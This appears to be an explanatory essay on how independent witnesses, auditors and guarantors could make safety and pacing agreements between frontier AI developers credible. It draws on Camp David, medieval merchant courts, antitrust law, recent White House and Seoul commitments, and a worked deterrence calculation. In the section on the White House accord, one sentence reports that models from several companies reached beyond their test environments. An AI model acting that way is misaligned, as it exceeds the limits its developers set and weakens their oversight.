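# Independent witnesses and guarantors for safety agreements between AI developers

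## What a witness and a guarantor are, and what problem they address

A witness to an agreement is an outside party that sees the parties make a promise and may report whether they keep it. A guarantor promises to act if one of them breaks it, and accepts some loss in doing so. Both roles come from diplomacy, where outside states often sign peace agreements as witnesses or guarantors. They have become relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make safety promises that no court or agency can enforce. One example is the White House accord, a voluntary commitment that six American companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

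Suppose developer A has the most capable model and developer B is behind. They promise each other not to train a more capable model until an agreed set of safeguards passes a test. No law requires them to wait, and no contract sets a penalty for breaking the promise.

Both A and B would rather wait together than race. But each would do best by training while the other waited, and worst by waiting while the other trained. B is behind and could catch up by training in secret, while an honest wait would preserve the gap. A already leads, so it has less to gain by cheating, but it could lose its lead, and it cannot tell from outside whether B is waiting or secretly training. So A may start its own run as a precaution, even if it never meant to cheat. This is a commitment problem, in which all the parties would gain from an agreement but each would later gain by breaking it.

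Much of the research on commitment problems concerns civil wars, where each side fears that the other will break the agreement once the fighting stops. *The Ties That Bind*, a working paper on peace agreements, finds that the two main remedies in this research are outside security guarantees during the transition and power-sharing afterwards. The paper adds a third, which is to write the settlement into the constitution. For AI, the rough counterpart to a constitutional provision would be legislation. Until a legislature acts, the easiest of these remedies to apply to AI is an outside party.

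More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies described much the same problem in a joint statement in the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they said that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating do not exist yet. They wanted those tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the statement but warned that pacing could do more harm than good. If he is right, there may be no agreement that benefits everyone, and A and B would then have a different problem that a witness cannot fix.

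### Why A and B might keep the promise anyway

Enforcement means compulsion by a court, regulator or state with legal power over the parties. Companies and governments keep many promises without it.

One reason is reputation, since a developer known for breaking its word may lose customers and staff. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and is describing his own strategy, but it seems plausible that firms competing for the same few researchers would care what those researchers think of them.

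Expected retaliation is another reason. If B learns that A has started training, B can start too, and A has gained little. But B's threat is weaker than A's because B is already behind. A may not mind very much if B retaliates, while retaliation by A would widen its lead.

A and B also expect to deal with each other again over later models and safeguards, and a developer that cheats will find it hard to get another agreement. How much this restrains each developer depends on how much it values future agreements compared with the gain from cheating once. If A believes that its next AI model will put it permanently ahead of B, it has little reason to care about later agreements.

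These deterrents fail if a breach stays hidden. B cannot retaliate against a training run it does not know about, and potential recruits cannot hold it against A. B may also wrongly suspect A of a breach and break the promise in response. An outside party that can see into both companies could correct either error, which is the basic argument for having a witness.

### Witnesses, guarantors and neighbouring roles

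The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a third state. A witness is a third party in this sense, and a guarantor may be one too, although it takes on a duty of its own.

Writers use these terms loosely. Fox and Jones (2025), in a study of agreements meant to end civil wars, list party, mediator, observer and witness as separate roles. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, counts verification, operational support and enforcement all as forms of third-party guarantee, so an inspector who only checks compliance would be a guarantor. It is more useful to distinguish the two by their role after a breach, when a guarantor has promised to act and a witness has no duty or power to punish.

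Several other roles are similar to these. A mediator helps A and B reach an agreement, and its work may end once they have signed. An auditor compares records or systems with a standard and gives an opinion, often only to the client; it acts as a witness if it is allowed to tell B or the public what it found at A. A depositary keeps the authoritative text, records who has joined or withdrawn and passes on notices, but does not judge whether anyone complies. An enforcer can compel A and B without their consent.

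A guarantor usually lacks that legal power and has to rely on leverage, meaning something it can withhold or impose that the promising party cares about, such as money, chips, market access or approval. Some guarantors have very little leverage. For example, a foundation that agrees to compensate B if A cheats is a guarantor, but A may not care whether the foundation has to pay.

For A and B the outside party could take any of these forms, from weakest to strongest:

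| Form | What it sees | What it may say | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature as witness | The signing | That A and B made this promise, in these words, on this date | Nothing further |
| Public register of promises | The text, and whatever A and B file about it | Who promised what, who has withdrawn, who has missed a date | Keep the register current and open |
| Periodic report | Documents and answers that A and B supply | Whether those facts fit the promise | Publish at fixed intervals |
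| Resident inspector | Systems, records and staff inside one company, day to day | Whatever its terms of access allow, from a private warning to a public incident report | Keep looking, and report as the terms require |
| Shared auditor | The same kinds of evidence at both A and B | Whether each passed the same test, without giving away trade secrets | Test both companies and give the results to both |
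| Guarantor with leverage | Perhaps very little, unless an inspector or auditor informs it | That a breach has happened and what will follow | Act against the party in breach, at a cost to itself |

A party's position in the ranking reflects its obligations better than its knowledge. A government that can withhold chips but has no inspector on site does not know when to withhold them, so in practice a party in the bottom row needs a party from one of the rows above.

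AI companies have begun to try resident inspectors, called embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to non-public systems, records or staff. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the evaluators verify safety practices, report incidents and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had started working with some evaluators by November.

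Peace agreements provide more evidence about guarantors. *International Third Parties and the Implementation of Comprehensive Peace Agreements*, which analyses how warring parties carried out settlements between 1989 and 2015, finds that outside parties who provide credible material resources help persuade reluctant domestic groups to follow through. A guarantor can therefore use rewards as well as threats as leverage.

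### What Jimmy Carter's signature obliged him to do

The Camp David Accords show how a witness's signature differs from anything else an outsider can contribute to an agreement. In September 1978 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, spent almost two weeks at Camp David with the American president, Jimmy Carter. They produced a *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978) and a second framework for a treaty between Egypt and Israel. Carter signed both documents as a witness, as JTA's *Agreements Subject to Negotiations* reported at the time. He also signed the peace treaty of 26 March 1979 as a witness, according to *Peacekeeping and the Egyptian-Israeli Treaty*.

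The signature obliged the United States to do almost nothing. Hassan (1983), in *The Legal Status of United States Involvement*, examined each document to see whether the signature had made the country a party. Under the general rule, a treaty imposes a duty on an outside state only if the parties intend it to and that state expressly accepts the duty in writing. The Middle East framework only invited the United States to join talks about implementation. Hassan classes the American role as "good offices", the term for a state's role in bringing two disputants together.

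Weller, Retter and Varga (2021), in *Witnesses and Guarantors*, find that merely designating a third party as a witness or guarantor has few legal consequences. If two developers name a guarantor but their agreement does not say what it must do, the guarantor is probably no more than a witness.

Besides signing the treaty, Carter asked Congress for $4.8 billion in additional assistance, according to Hassan, with $3 billion for Israel and $1.8 billion for Egypt, mostly as credits for buying arms. Israel's share included an $800 million grant to move two airbases out of the Sinai, which Israel was handing back. American aircraft would monitor the withdrawal, and if the UN Security Council failed to provide a peacekeeping force, Carter was prepared to see that another multinational force took its place. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the treaty records that the United States also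 extended an earlier commitment on Israel's oil supply from five years to fifteen. Some of this continued earlier practice. *The U.S. Involvement in Sinai* reports that the United States began stationing personnel there and using its assurances as inducements in 1975–76.

The United States had its own reasons to pay the $4.8 billion. Hassan cites an official estimate that the four Arab-Israeli wars between 1948 and 1973 had cost it much more, $55 billion to $70 billion.

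Carter came closest to giving a guarantee in a letter and a memorandum. The letter said that if either side violated the treaty or threatened to, the United States would, on request, consult with both and take whatever other action it considered appropriate. The State Department records identical letters to both leaders, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel-Egypt Peace Treaty* (1979) reproduces the one to Begin. Hassan mistakenly thought that only Egypt received the letter, and he based part of his argument against its legal force on that. His conclusion still mostly holds, because the wording lets the United States choose what action to take and makes everything subject to American constitutional processes.

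The memorandum, which the United States signed only with Israel, was more specific. The State Department's *Draft Memorandum of Agreement* includes diplomatic, economic and military measures among the possible responses to a breach. Once a violation had been demonstrated to its satisfaction, the United States would take the measures it "deems appropriate". The guarantor therefore kept the power to decide both whether a breach had occurred and how to respond.

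Egypt was furious, and its prime minister, Mostafa Khalil, objected in his *Letter From Egyptian Prime Minister Khalil to Secretary of State Vance* that economic aid and arms supplies would depend on the sole judgment of the United States. He also complained, in passages that Hassan reprints, that the text assumed Egypt would be the side to cheat and that he had seen it only a day before the ceremony. Carter seems to have noticed the imbalance, since on the draft he struck out one reference to Israel and wrote "Egypt" above others. The American government played the matter down as a "disagreement between friends", according to JTA's *U.S. Seeks to Defuse Egyptian Anger over U.S.-Israel Memorandum*. But Khalil's objection was reasonable, and B could make the same objection about a guarantor that was closer to A.

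The money remained a source of leverage for many years. The Center for Israel Education recounts that when Egypt elected Muhammad Morsi, an opponent of Israel, in 2012, people speculated about whether the United States would halt its aid if he reversed the treaty.

### Credibility and legitimacy

Credibility is the degree to which others have reason to expect that a party will keep its promise, and to act on that expectation. Legitimacy is the degree to which people accept an agreement as proper, whether or not the parties keep it. A witness may add either. If the other party would act differently without the witness, that suggests the witness adds credibility and not just legitimacy.

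Suppose an inspector at developer A reports every month that no new training run has begun, and developer B holds off on its own run because of those reports. The inspector adds credibility, because B would start training without the inspector. Now suppose B is waiting because it has run out of chips, while the reports reassure legislators and newspapers. The inspector then adds legitimacy, because removing the inspector would make the agreement look less respectable but would not change B's plans.

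Nobody can observe what B would have done without the witness, so the test has to rely on comparing cases that had a witness with similar cases that had none. The test should also be applied to A, because a witness might restrain A even if B pays no attention. Legitimacy can also lead to credibility indirectly. If public approval of the agreement makes a breach more damaging for A, and B knows this, then B's behaviour does depend on the witness.

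Carter's bare signature probably fails the test. It gave neither government a claim on the United States, and it is hard to imagine Israel leaving the Sinai on the strength of it. The aid, the flights and the oil plausibly pass, although nobody can rerun 1979 without them. (A refusal to sign would have alarmed both governments, but mainly because they would have wondered about the money.)

Several AI developers signed the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026 after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles' binding force is unclear. The King's involvement gives them standing, but it is unknown whether any company will train a model differently because of it.

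### Where A and B are unequal

A and B can differ in power in at least four ways, and each changes what an outsider would have to do.

- A's lead in capability. An agreement that stops both developers where they stand preserves the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this against Amodei's call for the industry to slow down: Anthropic, he points out, is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to pace. Amodei concedes a related tension. A leading company can pull others towards better practices with more force, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".
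- Money and chips. A developer with steady profits can sit out a delay that would exhaust the patience of a poorer rival's investors. Chips determine how quickly a developer could resume training, and therefore how much its threat to retaliate is worth.
- The home government. A state can shield its own developer from a foreign guarantor, or push it to go faster than it wants. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. If A is American and B is Chinese, the government best able to withhold chips from B is also A's host.
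- Control of the information that the witness needs. What an inspector knows about A's training runs comes from A's own logs, machines and employees. Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily, by Amodei's account, and a company that opens its doors by choice can also choose which ones. This gives A power over the witness, and A would have it even if B were just as rich and just as advanced.

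## What AI developers have promised since 2023, and why nobody can enforce it

Groups of AI developers have made three main safety promises since 2023. Each time, governments brought the companies together and announced the result, but set no penalty for breaking the promise.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
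| Who promised | Seven companies, later sixteen | Sixteen companies at first, from several countries | Six American companies |
| Who convened them | The Biden administration | The British and South Korean governments | President Trump, who also signed |
| Main promise | Test models before release and share information about risks | Set limits on severe risk and hold back any model that would exceed them | Put four layers of controls and audits in place |
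| Outside check | Testing by independent experts | Each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | An external auditor or evaluator, whom the text does not name |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The first seven companies to make commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced the commitments on 21 July 2023, according to the Associated Press article *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). Officials had written the terms in consultation with technology leaders. A commentary from the time, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, notes that the companies may already have been following most of the terms. If so, the promises did little to solve the commitment problem, because the companies were not tempted to break them.

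The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main terms. The companies would test models internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, label AI-generated content with watermarks or something similar, and share information about risks and vulnerabilities. Terms that concerned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined on 12 September, when the commerce secretary and the president's chief of staff convened them. Apple joined later.

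Each company made these promises to the government and the public. Google did not promise OpenAI anything, so OpenAI had no claim against Google if Google skipped a test.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects replaced them. But FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that after Trump won the November 2024 election, only some of the sixteen signatories would say explicitly that they still stood by them. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that Trump would not honour the commitments in full. Since the companies had made the commitments, not Trump, her remark suggests that she saw pressure from the White House as the main reason for companies to comply.

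Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first sixteen signatories included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

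Of the three sets of promises, this one came closest to a promise about pace, because a developer that kept it might sometimes have to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds. If developers A and B from the previous section had both signed, A could have set a higher threshold than B and kept training after B had stopped, without either breaking its promise.

The Seoul commitments also gave outsiders little to do. Companies promised to take input on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part in assessing risks and in checking that the company followed its own framework, so a company could comply by saying that none did.

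### The text of the White House accord

The White House accord has fewer signatories and a narrower subject. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
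2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the reference to hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

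It is hard to tell how firmly the six companies have committed themselves. The signatories write that companies "should" implement the four layers, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, takes "should" as a suggestion. Yet they also write that they "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices, and add towards the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. That last statement turns the recommendation into a promise but sets no date, so a company that had done nothing by the following summer could still claim that it was committed.

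The outside auditor's task is also limited, because it covers only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer installed weak controls that worked as designed, the auditor could truthfully report that they were operating as intended. To find them too weak, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company.

A legal analysis in the *National Law Review* finds that the agreement has no rules on who may serve as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how an auditor should test. The government neither selects nor approves auditors, no federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties. The analysis considers these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement but also its main weakness, because an evaluator hired and paid by the company differs from one appointed by an independent body.

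The companies also do not have to publish the audits. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so it may never serve as a witness for outsiders. OpenAI could receive a damning report without Anthropic ever hearing of it. The audits may still help OpenAI's directors catch a problem that managers missed, but they give a competitor no reason to slow down.

Trump signed too, and his role is ambiguous. According to Eastland, he called the document "morally binding" and told reporters he had signed it as president. But the measures are commitments by the companies, and he did not commit to doing anything if they broke them. By the definitions used here, he is a witness, much like Carter at Camp David before the aid and the aircraft. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee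 AI safety but did not name its members or explain how it would work.

According to the same report, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, were among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments. No Chinese company signed, although one had signed in Seoul. More important for A and B, none of the four layers limits how quickly a company may train a more capable model, so all six signatories could comply fully and still race.

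### The dates set on 3 December 2026

The most recent step came on 3 December 2026, when members of the Trump administration's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates. CNA (2026) gives the terms from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
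- By 31 January 2027 the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

These dates make the promises much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. A missed date would embarrass the White House as well as the company.

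But the first date is only for hiring an auditor. The White House announced no date for finishing or publishing an audit. The hiring is also due a month before the minimum standards, so the auditor may start work before there are standards to measure the company against. The standards are "internal", which could mean that all six companies adopt the same minimum or that each writes its own. If each writes its own, the standards will have the same problem as the Seoul thresholds.

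The board committee has the loosest deadline, since the companies only "aim" to meet it. The committee is also the only body whose stated job is to review compliance, and its members sit on the board of the company under review.

### What is still only proposed

AI developers have no publicly known direct agreement on the pace of AI development, though a secret one is possible. The public can see only a letter from employees, two essays by one chief executive and some talks about standards.

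The letter is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier developers described in the previous section. Its signatories asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says the leading AI companies signed the statement, whereas Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, attributes it to high-ranking employees. The difference matters because employees who sign a public letter do not commit their employer to anything.

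In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan. The first step was embedded evaluators, which Amodei considered the key to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic promised to accept them regardless of what its rivals did. The second was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some forms of this coordination would need government support. The third was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

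Only the second step would be an agreement between developers like the one A and B want. Amodei did not propose a figure for the limit, a way to measure the rate of progress or a consequence for exceeding the limit. These terms would be difficult to settle. For example, a limit on computing power would be fairly easy to define, but a developer could still make its models more capable by finding better training methods.

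By November Amodei's emphasis had moved towards legislation. In the September version, the second step was for companies to coordinate with government support. In the sequel, he summarises it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily, but he describes those actions as unilateral. A law would remove much of the problem for American developers, because they would no longer have to trust one another. Until Congress passes one, the sequel's commitments apply only to Anthropic.

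Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a standards body, which remains a proposal. The industry already has a similar body, the Frontier Model Forum, which those three companies and Microsoft announced soon after the 2023 commitments. Its aims include safety research, best practices and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and others, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. A new body would add most by setting a minimum standard that auditors could test against, which the White House accord lacks. Setting a limit on the pace of AI development would raise different legal issues.

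### Why competitors cannot simply sign a contract

American competition law makes it very risky for A and B to sign a court-enforced contract not to train beyond a certain point, with a large payment due from whoever broke it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Judges treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without considering their benefits. They assess others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to delay better models limits the quality and supply of what A and B sell, so a judge could treat it either way. A judge would probably weigh the harm and benefits of a shared safety test, because courts tend to be more tolerant of industry standards.

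A safety motive gives developers limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that Congress had already chosen competition and that a defendant could not excuse a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A and B would be making a similar argument about a race to train models.

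The government has also treated a joint slowdown in innovation as a violation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of pollution controls. They settled later that year. The carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, while A and B would delay one that might endanger it. That is a large moral difference, but in both cases rivals agree that none of them will get ahead.

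So a contract could leave A and B worse off than an informal understanding. If A broke it, a court would probably refuse to make A pay, since courts do not generally enforce illegal agreements. The signed document would be evidence against both companies, and private plaintiffs who prove that a violation injured them can recover three times their losses. Consumer-protection law can also be used to take a company to court for misleading its customers, but it does not give B the right to make A hold back.

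### The lawsuit against four developers

The first legal challenge came less than a week after Amodei's September essay, before any pact was public. Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which signed the White House accord as xAI. They filed in federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026 and want to represent subscribers nationwide (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026).

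According to Huamani, the plaintiffs' case rests mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs argue that this amounted to a deal between the companies to progress more slowly than they would if they were competing, and that it reduces the value of a subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They trace the coordination back to the employees' letter in July.

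The plaintiffs complain that the four took a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control safety.

The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove that an agreement exists. Altman, Musk and Hassabis can approve of an essay without promising to do what it proposes, and American courts generally require more than evidence that rivals acted alike. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. But even a weak case could make developers more cautious. The plaintiffs cite a letter that asked for government help as evidence of a private conspiracy, so a company lawyer might advise against sending anyone to the next meeting.

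### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that it would help for the American government to mediate the talks between companies "or at least enable" them. In the *Los Angeles Times* version of Huamani's story, Amodei adds that officials would not have to take part but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

A waiver for conversations would let A and B discuss what they fear and how to test for it, but it would not clearly let them agree to stop training, which carries the greatest legal risk. The Justice Department can say that it does not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers still could. A dependable exemption would have to come from Congress, which has created such exemptions before. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 can give companies a defence against competition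 claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved.

Hiscott and Hendrycks suggest that the White House accord might already serve as the waiver, because the companies promised in it to meet regularly on standards and the president signed it. They think this could be its most important feature. The accord may well reassure the companies that the administration will not prosecute them for attending those meetings, but a judge hearing a private claim would have little reason to treat a voluntary document with no legal force as an exemption. The promise also covers standards and best practices, which would be hard to read as including a limit on pace.

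A and B could also negotiate through a neutral party, as Amodei suggested when he asked the government to mediate. Each would give the mediator its training plans and test results, and the mediator would tell both only whether each had met the standard. Neither would see the other's plans, which removes one concern of competition authorities. But courts can find that rivals made an illegal agreement even if they dealt only with a go-between. The arrangement carries the least legal risk if the mediator publishes a standard and A and B each decide separately whether to follow it. If the mediator passes on the message that A will wait provided B does, A and B have made the same pact as if they had dealt with each other directly.

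Altman replied to Amodei that the companies need not wait for any of this. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that it did not need "an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs would partly agree, since they accept that each company may slow down on its own.

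Altman is right about much of the work. A developer can admit evaluators, publish its test results or delay a model without asking a competitor's permission. Before the White House accord existed, Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to embed evaluators in its own company. But Altman was careful to speak of beginning the work, and he did not claim that rivals could lawfully agree on a speed limit. B can already stop training by itself, but it takes a legal risk if it and A exchange promises to stop together.

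## The case that a witness makes promises credible

People who think a witness makes promises credible argue that rivals and the public can't punish a breach they don't know about. On this view, a witness needs no power of its own because it can report breaches to those who can punish them.

The best-known version of the argument is about medieval merchants.

### Judges who could not make anyone pay

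In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how European merchants could trust strangers when no state would enforce a contract between them. At the fairs of Champagne, for example, a merchant might promise goods of the same quality as his samples, deliver something worse and never come back. The buyer could win a judgment against him, but the judge could not enforce it once the merchant had left.

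In the model, two merchants who trade honestly each earn 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1 and leaves the partner with a loss, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. If merchants know how all the others have behaved and care enough about future trade, honesty can last even among those who never meet twice, because a cheat's next partner will punish him. When nobody knows anything about a stranger's past, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

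The authors then add a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to do anything. Each trade goes like this:

1. Each merchant may pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated him may bring a case, at his own expense, but only if he paid for the check in step 1.
4. The judge decides the case correctly and awards damages.
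5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. If he refuses, the judge records it and tells any later partner who asks.

Merchants turn away anyone with an unpaid judgment, so a cheat who refuses to pay loses all his future trade. The damages must be high enough to wipe out the profit from cheating and make complaining worthwhile for the victim, but low enough that the cheat would rather pay than give up trading. This can work even in bad conditions. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, a complaint costs three times the profit from a trade, and half the value of any damages is lost in the transfer. Merchants still stay honest if they value the next trade at least nine-tenths as much as the present one.

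Milgrom and colleagues argue that self-interest, without any public spirit, is enough to make a merchant refuse to trade with someone who owes another merchant an unpaid judgment. A merchant who doesn't check for unpaid judgments loses the right to sue, and his partner, who knows this, will cheat him. If he checks and finds one, he expects the partner to cheat, so he loses nothing by walking away.

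The judge may be corrupt. The paper considers a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest merchant pays him. A merchant who pays once can expect more demands, so he does better to refuse and stay away, and the judge loses his fee. The paper treats bribes to hide a real debt as a harder problem and does not solve it. That problem is also more worrying for AI, because a developer that has broken its promise would gain a lot from a witness's silence.

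The historical evidence is weaker than the model. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Truth on the Market's 2025 appraisal, *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers doubt whether the merchants' law ever existed as a legal code. Even Milgrom and colleagues say that the organisers controlled who entered and left the fairs and jailed merchants caught cheating there. Their paper is therefore a good argument that record-keeping could sustain honest trade, but poor evidence that it ever did so without coercion.

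Frontier AI also has only a few developers, whereas a merchant who cheated at the fairs risked losing hundreds of possible partners. Milgrom and colleagues point out that reputation works better in larger groups. With only A and B, A's incentive to keep its promise depends almost entirely on how likely B is to discover a breach and how B would react.

### How good the witness has to be

A small calculation shows how much a witness could change. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the argument. The assumptions are:

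- Time runs in equal periods, with no known last one.
- In each period a developer gets R if both keep the promise and P if both race. A developer that secretly trains while the other waits gets T, which is more than R. R is more than P.
- In each period there is a chance p that a secret breach comes to light. From the next period on, both race for good.
- Each developer gives the next period a weight of d compared with the present one, where d is between 0 and 1.
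- The witness never makes a false accusation, and B believes its reports.

If A keeps the promise for ever, it gets R now, d times R next period, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Call the value of breaking the promise V. A gets T in the first period. After that, with chance p, it gets P for ever, and with chance 1 − p it is back where it started, with its breach still secret:

V = T + d[pP/(1 − d) + (1 − p)V]

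Solving for V and comparing it with R/(1 − d) shows that A does at least as well by keeping the promise when

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The top of the fraction reflects the extra gain from cheating, and the bottom reflects what A loses later if the agreement collapses. The threshold is the same if A plans to cheat for one period and then stop.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8. The threshold for p is then 0.25. Without a witness, a breach might come to light only through a leak or a suspiciously good product, so suppose p is 0.1. Keeping the promise is worth 15 to A and breaking it is worth about 19.3, so A breaks it. A witness who raises p to 0.4 reduces the value of breaking it to about 12.7, so A keeps it. The witness achieves this without punishing anyone, by cutting the average time a breach stays secret from ten periods to two and a half.

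The results change quite a lot when the developers are unequal. A leader may lose less from a race because it expects to stay ahead, which means a higher P.

| Developer | Numbers that change | Lowest p that keeps it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival | None | 0.25 |
| Leader that loses less from a race | P = 2 | 0.50 |
| Leader that hardly minds a race | P = 2.6 | 1.25, which is impossible |
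| Leader that also gains less by cheating | P = 2, T = 4 | 0.25 |
| Developer that cares much less about the future | d = 0.5 | 1.00 |

The witness with p = 0.4 can therefore restrain B but not a leader with P = 2. B can work this out and would be unwise to sign. It might ask for a closer inspection of A than of itself. But if P is above 2.5, no inspection is close enough, because A would break the promise even if it were certain to be caught after one period.

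A leader may also be less tempted to cheat, as in the fourth row. If A is already ahead, secret training might earn it 4 instead of 5, and then an ordinary witness is good enough again. Being ahead therefore makes A harder to restrain only if it reduces A's fear of a race more than it reduces A's gain from cheating.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the payoffs stay the same over time. A secret training run could give A a lead that no later retaliation would undo. Even a witness who catches the breach in the next period might be too late, so A and B would need someone to spot the preparations for such a run.

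### What false alarms do

Now suppose the witness sometimes reports a breach when both developers have kept the promise. With the original numbers, a false alarm in 5% of periods lowers the value of keeping the promise from 15 to about 13.3. Two honest developers would also end up racing after twenty periods, on average.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because A gets less protection from behaving well. With these numbers, each percentage point of false alarms raises the detection rate the witness needs by two points, so an over-suspicious witness could do more harm than one that misses a few breaches. At 5% the threshold is 0.35, so a witness with p = 0.4 still deters A. Above 7.5%, A would rather cheat, even though this witness catches breaches as often as before.

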